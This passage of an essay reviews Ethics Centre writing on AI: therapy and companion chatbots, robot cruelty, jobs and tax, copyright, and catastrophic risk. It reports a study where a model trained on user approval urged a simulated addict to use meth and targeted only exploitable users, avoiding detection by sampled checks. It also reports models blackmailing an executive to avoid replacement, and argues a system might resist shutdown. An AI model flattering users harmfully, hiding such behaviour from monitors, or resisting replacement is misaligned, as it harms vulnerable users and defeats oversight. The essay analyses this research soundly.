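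A lawsuit against Character.AI is her main example of unclear accountability. The mother of a 14-year-old user who died had sued the company and Google, and both denied responsibility. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones, before a trial could establish who was responsible.

Novakovic's most alarming example concerns flattery. She writes that a researcher posing as a recovering addict told Meta's model Llama 3 that he was struggling to work without methamphetamine, and that it told him to take a small hit. The exchange comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), but the addict, "Pedro", was a character in a simulation rather than a researcher, as Live Science also reported, and the researchers had further trained Llama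 3 to win approval from simulated users. In its private notes the model wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy."

The example therefore isn't evidence of how the Llama 3 that Meta released would treat an addict, but it supports her wider argument better than she realised. The researchers found that even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to identify those users and behave well with everybody else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful advice. Micah Carroll, one of the lead researchers, told the Washington Post, in an article stored by the AI Incident Database, that he hadn't expected major companies to adopt such methods so soon. OpenAI had just used versions of them in an update to ChatGPT, steering it towards answers that users would mark with a thumbs-up.

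Developers choose how much their chatbots flatter users, and they don't all choose the same. Researchers in New York and London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis and tested how several chatbots responded to him. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user down. None of these chatbots had a therapist's duties and, as far as anyone knows, none had feelings, so neither duties nor feelings can explain the difference.

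A trial of a chatbot called Therabot comes closest to testing what happens without the commercial pressure. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, who built Therabot for treatment, reported the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They gave the chatbot for four weeks to about half of 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression and by 31% among those with anxiety, clearly more than among people on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

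Novakovic ends by asking whether the appearance of care is enough for healing. It seems to have been enough to help the trial's participants while the trial lasted. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were getting nothing, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to improve. The trial also had no group seeing a human therapist. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so a company citing these results for its app would need to provide the same supervision.

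### AI partners

Bai, whose sliding scale for disgraced artists was discussed earlier, won her age group in the Centre's 2025 writing competition with *Love and the machine*, an essay about people who form relationships with chatbots such as Replika and Blush. She argues that these apps turn intimacy into a product. Users pay to unlock more customisable or sexual features, so the company profits from loneliness. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the chatbot feels anything. Paying for company isn't always wrong, and people pay counsellors and dating agencies. But a good counsellor wants the client to need fewer sessions, while an app that charges by the month loses a customer when the user finds a partner.

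Bai also argues that human relationships build character, because people learn patience and forgiveness by living through misunderstandings and disappointments. A chatbot that always affirms its user gives them no practice at this. Bai rejects the defence that a private relationship with a chatbot harms nobody, arguing that love is more than a private preference because it shapes the person who loves and the community around them.

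A developer could build a chatbot that disagrees and sulks, which would give its user some practice in patience. Forgiveness is harder to reproduce, because to forgive someone you have to believe that they wronged you, and a chatbot can't wrong you if it has no inner experience. This part of Bai's argument does depend on the premise about inner experience. It is also weaker for the people she exempts, who can't form relationships for physical or psychological reasons, because the chatbot doesn't replace any practice they would otherwise get.

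Bai supports her warning about dependence with findings from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, and with "a Cornell University study" of voice chatbots. These are almost certainly the same research. Her summary of the Cornell study closely follows the abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues, who worked at MIT and OpenAI. They posted the paper on a website that Cornell hosted.

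Researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

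People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier by the end, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. Bai presents this as an effect of heavy use. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use, and someone whose month went badly may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. The Guardian gave the same warning in a report that MIT News summarised. Even the heaviest use was under 28 minutes a day, and the average was just over five, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend every evening with an AI partner.

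The randomised comparisons give Bai only mixed support. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier (on a scale from one to four) than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent (on a scale from one to five). Among heavy users, those assigned impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own. Most participants had never used a companion app. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab say in their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, that emotional use of ChatGPT is rare. Both of their studies excluded anyone who gave an age under 18.

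Participants in the trial who saw the chatbot as a friend, or thought it shared their emotions, were more dependent on it. Yet at ordinary levels of use, the expressive voice, the most human-sounding version, was associated with less loneliness and dependence than plain text. Making the product sound less human might therefore not protect the people Dean is worried about.

### Cruelty to robots

Two older articles discuss what people owe to machines that resemble them. Middleton (2017), in *Bladerunner, Westworld and sexbot suffering*, begins with Jeremy Bentham's view that how we should treat animals depends on whether they can suffer. By that test, the owner of a robot that only mimics suffering may smash it like a phone. But she doubts that anyone can comfortably watch a man beat and rape Dolores, a robot in the TV series *Westworld*, and she asks what we would say if the robots looked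 like children.

Middleton applies the three ethical theories to the question. A virtue ethicist would object, because good people don't act out such fantasies. A utilitarian might allow it if it kept violent people away from human victims, though she stresses that nobody has shown that it would. A deontologist, she says, would follow the rules and see no problem unless the law banned it. Her account of deontology confuses moral duty with law. Immanuel Kant, the most famous deontologist, thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it dulls the sympathy people need in dealing with one another, and his argument also applies to a robot that feels nothing.

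Smith (2019) relies on the same idea in *If humans bully robots there will be dire consequences*. Vandals beheaded hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, two weeks into its trip across the United States. People kicked delivery robots, and children in Japan attacked robots in shopping malls so often that designers programmed the machines to avoid small people. Smith asks whether rudeness to machines will make us ruder to each other. Most of her evidence is the opinion of consultants and psychologists. The only research she mentions comes from Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab, who says a person's tendency towards empathy is related to how they treat a robot.

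Smith's argument requires that kicking a robot makes people cruel, not just that it may reveal cruelty, as Darling suggests. The nearest well-studied comparison is with violent video games, and the evidence there doesn't support Smith's claim. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein surveyed about a thousand British teenagers and their carers in 2019 and found no link between playing such games and aggressive behaviour. A robot that screams when hit is more lifelike than a game, so the result may not apply to robots.

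## Jobs, income and loss of human control

Longstaff expects AI to take over most paid tasks, including diagnosis, and to leave people the work that is valuable because a person does it, such as a doctor consoling a patient.

In *AI might pose a risk to humanity, but it could also transform it*, Longstaff (2024) says he can't imagine a business turning down the savings from machines, because in a competitive market "the lower cost option will always win". Earlier machines mostly replaced labourers and artisans, but AI can do office work, so he expects the middle class to bear at least as much of the loss this time. He thinks an angry middle class is politically explosive. In his 2025 article on rediscovering our humanity, he said the middle class would probably be hit harder than the working class.

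Longstaff then turns to tax. Australia raises much of its revenue from wages, so if wages shrink, the government has less money just as more people need help. He lists some possible responses, including a tax on automated systems, higher company tax, a broader consumption tax and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), but doesn't choose between them. Finally, he separates work from jobs. For centuries people raised children and kept cultures alive without an employer, and he thinks they could find meaning that way again if someone covered their living costs.

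### Jobs and tax revenue in 2026

Official figures don't yet show the losses he predicts. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) used data up to February 2026 and found no large-scale job loss from AI. It did find slower growth in the occupations most exposed to automation, where employment had grown by 5.6% since the launch of ChatGPT, against 9.5% in the least exposed, according to Information Age's *AI not causing mass layoffs in Australia says govt*. Some of that gap may be unrelated to AI, since the least exposed jobs include care work, which was growing anyway.

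In an Australian Bureau of Statistics survey, reported in *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), about 82% of employers said AI hadn't affected their number of vacancies, 4% said it had reduced them, and fewer than 1% said it had increased them. In media and telecommunications, 16% reported a reduction. The survey counts businesses rather than jobs, so a bank with thousands of staff can count the same as a café with six, and it didn't cover people who already had jobs. The Bureau also reported in *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026) that unemployment reached 4.9% in October, the highest in five years, but an ordinary economic slowdown can also cause such a rise.

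The clearest warning concerns young people. In a Reserve Bank staff note, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, Major (2026) found tentative signs of weaker outcomes in occupations exposed to AI, particularly for younger workers. Research from other countries usually found that firms hired fewer beginners rather than sacking existing staff. Sarah Hunter, an assistant governor of the bank, made the same point in a speech quoted in MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026).

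This fits only part of what Longstaff says about the middle class. Major's most exposed group includes clerical workers as well as software developers. Johnstone, in *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk*, lists accountancy and advertising beside telemarketing, which has never been a comfortable middle-class career. Longstaff is right that office work is exposed, but the first people to lose out seem to be graduates who haven't yet got an office job. They may react quite differently from a manager who loses one after twenty years.

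The figures count against the speed he expected in 2020, when he wrote that mass employment would soon end, but they don't refute his mechanism. The Department's data stopped in February, and AI models have improved a lot since then. Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, reports that the Treasury also sees limited effects so far but expects them to accelerate.

He has identified a real weakness in Australia's tax system. MacroBusiness' *It's official* (2026) cites OECD data showing that Australia taxes average workers' incomes more heavily than most rich countries, while its consumption taxes are relatively low. CPA Australia's *How AI will reshape Australia's taxation system* (2026) quotes a speaker at an accountants' forum who called falling revenue "inevitable" if nothing in the system changes.

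However, the government is counting on AI to help its budget. The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), which looks forty years ahead, opens with a chapter on AI. Switzer (2026) says in *2065* that the treasurer's long-run projections rely on AI raising productivity, and that this could come at workers' expense. Income tax revenue would rise if AI doubled what an hour of work produces and wages rose with it, but it could fall even as the economy grew if the gains went to the owners of the machines.

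### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

In 2025, Longstaff wrote that radiologists and pathologists will be among the first to become redundant, because AI can already find some cancers faster and better than a doctor. This is his only prediction specific enough to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, made a similar prediction in 2016, when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists.

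Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, that vacancies were at an all-time high, and that radiologists' average income had risen 48% in ten years. This happened even though the AI software works. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI support cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44% without missing more cancers.

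Longstaff's rule about the lower-cost option assumes that either a person or a machine does the whole job. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. When reading gets faster and cheaper, doctors order more scans, and someone still has to take legal responsibility for the results. So a cheaper machine can raise demand for the person who works with it. That demand lasts only while the work still requires a person. If software reads scans better alone than with a doctor checking it, and regulators and insurers accept that, Longstaff's rule may eventually hold.

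### Work without a job

Longstaff cites two societies as evidence that people can live well without jobs. Indigenous Australians had rich and meaningful lives without employers, and the citizens of ancient Athens had time for politics because slaves did the labour. He suggests having machines do that labour instead.

The people in Longstaff's examples owned or had access to what supported them, though he doesn't mention this. Indigenous Australians had access to land that fed them, and the Athenians who lived off slaves owned those slaves. A claims assessor who loses her job doesn't own the software that replaces her. Longstaff imagines that much of the new work might be unpaid, or supported by barter of food and art, but people would still need money for rent. By 2025 he had recognised this problem, and his article ends by asking, without answering, how society will fund the work only humans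 can do.

He also says people need jobs primarily for the income. Marie Jahoda and colleagues found otherwise in *Marienthal* (1933), their study of an Austrian village whose one big factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many lost track of their days. They were also very poor, so the study can't show what they would have done with a decent income. The Ethics Centre's 2023 framework article warned of this kind of loss, saying that AI could harm the meaning people get from work as well as their pay.

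### Artists, copyright and shared wealth

Dean (2023), in *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, applied a similar argument to artists. He illustrated the article with a picture of Socrates taking a selfie, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and admitted that a photographer or picture library would otherwise have earned money for the image.

Dean divides artists into three groups. Amateurs don't depend on sales, and a few "purists" sell work on the strength of their names, so AI poses little threat to either group. It threatens the third group, professionals who make jingles, advertisements and restaurant decorations to a client's brief. But he argues that the market had already harmed these professionals by making them produce what sells rather than what they want to make. In his view, it also discourages anyone who assumes that art isn't worth making if it isn't good enough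 to sell. He concludes that capitalism is the greater threat. He proposes letting AI create wealth and sharing it through a basic income, arts funding or a shorter working week, so that people can make art without having to sell it.

Some evidence suggests that the remedy would work. In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 randomly chosen eligible artists €325 a week. In the early results, they spent several hours a week more on their art than a comparison group did. But that money came from ordinary taxes. Dean says his plan would probably take decades, and an illustrator who lost her clients in 2023 can't wait that long. Hearing that capitalism is the root cause doesn't help her much either, because AI was what changed her income that year.

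Dean rejected the quicker remedy of suing. He thought it far from clear that American courts would find generative AI illegal, and doubted they would even make companies let artists opt out of training data.

The rulings since then have been mixed. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco decided cases brought by authors. William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little evidence of harm to their sales, but added that in many circumstances such training would be illegal. The illustrators' suit against Stability AI and others survived an attempt to dismiss it in 2024.

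European courts were also divided. In November 2025 Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI in London, and a week later a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised. Australia's government had ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October.

So Dean's doubt was reasonable as far as American law on training goes. But his description of the lawsuits as an attempt to put the genie back in the bottle does not fit Anthropic's settlement. The company kept building models and paid some of its money to people whose work it had used, which is a small version of the sharing Dean wants. That sharing was very patchy. The settlement covered only books that Anthropic had pirated and that met the settlement's rules on copyright registration, so an illustrator whose pictures had trained an image generator got nothing from it.

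### Lao's case for taxing automation

Dean and Longstaff both need a way to collect AI's gains. *The ethics of AI's untaxed future* (Lao, 2025) considers the best-known proposal, Bill Gates's robot tax. Gates argued in 2017 that because the government taxes the income of a factory worker earning $50,000, it should tax a robot doing the same work at a similar level. Lao adds that without such a measure, companies unfairly keep the savings while workers and the public pay for the unemployment. A tax could also slow automation and pay for retraining, which she doubts can keep up by itself.

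Lao concedes that taxing productive tools could make a country less competitive, especially if others don't follow, and that it is hard to say which machines count or how much of a company's profit came from AI. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. Lao therefore calls a blanket robot tax impractical for now and suggests gradual changes that would discourage technology that replaces workers but not technology that helps them.

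The distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them is hard to apply because the same tool often does both. A chatbot that answers half of a bank's calls, for example, replaces some staff and helps the others. Major notes that occupations more exposed to automation also tend to be more exposed to AI that assists workers.

The title of Lao's essay is also a little misleading, because Australia already taxes some of the gain. A worker on $50,000 pays very roughly $6,000 a year in income tax and Medicare levy. If software replaces her for $10,000 a year, her employer's profit rises by $40,000, and at the 30% company rate the government collects $12,000, which is more than she paid. If the software instead costs $40,000 and comes from an American company, the employer's profit rises by only $10,000, Australia collects $3,000, and much of the rest of the gain may be taxed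 elsewhere. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers, as Longstaff's first step implies, there may be almost no extra profit to tax.

The gap in revenue therefore depends on who ends up with the money, and a tax on robots has the wrong target. Taxes on consumption and on AI suppliers' local earnings would capture that money better. So would a tax on land, which can't be moved abroad. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a land tax in an essay that Dean quotes. Even a likely payer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, appears to accept the general idea, judging by the headline of a Women's Agenda article about his visit to Canberra, *This AI CEO says taxes needed for coming inequality*.

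Lao's evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She says AI is predicted to create 69 million jobs and eliminate 83 million by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. Two months earlier, The Ethics Centre had published an event summary that gave figures of 170 million jobs created and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Lao's figures come from the World Economic Forum's 2023 report, and the event summary's come from the Forum's 2025 report.

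Both reports add up the effects of many trends, including ageing populations and the shift to clean energy, so the change from a net loss to a net gain doesn't mean that AI had become good for employment. Lao and the Centre were wrong to attribute the totals to AI. The later report also scaled its estimates to 1.2 billion jobs, up from 673 million in the earlier one, and expected AI and information processing alone to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million. A net gain also doesn't help people who can't do the new jobs. Catriona Wallace, an AI ethicist who spoke at the Centre's event, said most displaced workers probably wouldn't be retrained for the new roles.

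Lao's main Australian example was also out of date when she published it. She writes that Commonwealth Bank replaced 45 roles with an AI chatbot. The bank announced this in July 2025, but in August, after a challenge from the Finance Sector Union, it admitted that the roles weren't redundant, apologised, and offered the staff their jobs back. The union said calls had been increasing and managers had been answering phones. The full episode is a better argument for caution than Lao's version, because it shows that companies can dismiss people in the expectation that a machine will be cheaper, and find out afterwards that it isn't.

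### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

The 2023 framework article already raised concerns beyond jobs, predicting that AI would probably slip from human control at some stage. That March, many researchers and business leaders had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wanted an indefinite worldwide ban that countries would enforce with military force.

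The Ethics Centre sympathised with the letter's aims without quite endorsing a pause. It said that, under "ought before can", developers should stop, or at least delay, where AI poses an unacceptable risk. But it thought a general pause unlikely, because no country or company wants to fall behind, few would comply without a military threat, and few governments would go to war over it.

The bans on biological weapons, which it cites as proof that people can renounce a technology, complicate this. Most countries accepted that ban without anyone threatening war, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran a huge weapons programme anyway. AI may be easier to police in one respect, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers. Governments could monitor or withhold those chips long before anyone considered bombing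 a data centre.

No pause followed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the first letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets conditions instead of a six-month deadline, which makes more sense because the six months were never tied to any particular safety result.

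### Chatonsky's panel and the burden of proof

Chatonsky, who doesn't ask for a pause, argues that an AI could be catastrophic without hating people. It only has to value something more than human wellbeing and be able to act on it, just as builders destroy an ant nest without feeling anything about ants. He admits that the probability is uncertain, but says the loss could be irreversible. He compares the risk with climate change, which has an international scientific panel, a treaty and mandatory company reporting, while AI has a few underfunded institutes and some voluntary promises.

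He cites as evidence an Anthropic experiment in which most of sixteen models tried to blackmail an executive when threatened with replacement. The study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), supports his general account, but the researchers had deliberately built a fictional scenario that left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

He proposes an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence, independent of companies and of any single government, that would report about every six months, build shared tests and define dangerous capabilities. A body much like this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, already existed when he wrote. The United Nations General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. Its members serve as individual experts and summarise research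 without prescribing policy. But it reports only once a year and has no mandate to run tests.

Chatonsky's article would have been stronger if it had argued for giving that panel more to do. The climate panel he uses as a model also fits his aims less well than he suggests. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives the findings political weight but does little to insulate them from politics. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere directly, whereas much of the evidence about AI is held by the companies. An AI panel would need laws that require the companies to hand it over.

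Some AI safety laws already exist, which Chatonsky overlooks when he says there is no mandatory safety testing. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and its law protects employees who report dangers, as Chatonsky also requests. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Australia has relied on less binding arrangements. Women's Agenda reports that Anthropic's memorandum with the government includes a promise of cooperation with the AI Safety Institute but no enforceable obligations.

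Chatonsky's boldest claim is that the burden of proof should lie with people who say everything is fine. Drug companies similarly have to show trial results before they can sell a medicine. But he also says no one can reliably verify that a highly capable system shares its makers' intentions. If so, no developer can meet a strict burden, and his principle leads to the kind of indefinite ban Yudkowsky wanted, not to a panel that writes reports. A weaker version would fit his proposal better. Developers would have to pass the best tests available, which would get harder as systems became more capable.

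Earlier the same month, Dean had written that nobody has yet seen an AI "choose its own goals to pursue", and that a model's apparent desires come from its developers. He had sounded less sure at the Centre's event in 2025, where he said a tool might have its own intentions, goals and interests. His 2026 statement sounds like a reply to Chatonsky, but both can be right. A system told to maximise profits may resist being switched off, because it can't maximise anything once it is off. It could endanger people who get in its way even though it didn't choose the goal.

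The fact that goals come from developers is also less reassuring if models do some of the developing. Chatonsky notes that in February 2026 OpenAI described one of its models as "instrumental in creating itself", because the company had used it to debug its own training and diagnose its test results. This doesn't show a model choosing its own goals, but a model that misunderstood what its developers wanted could pass the misunderstanding on to the next model it helped build, even while trying to be loyal to them.
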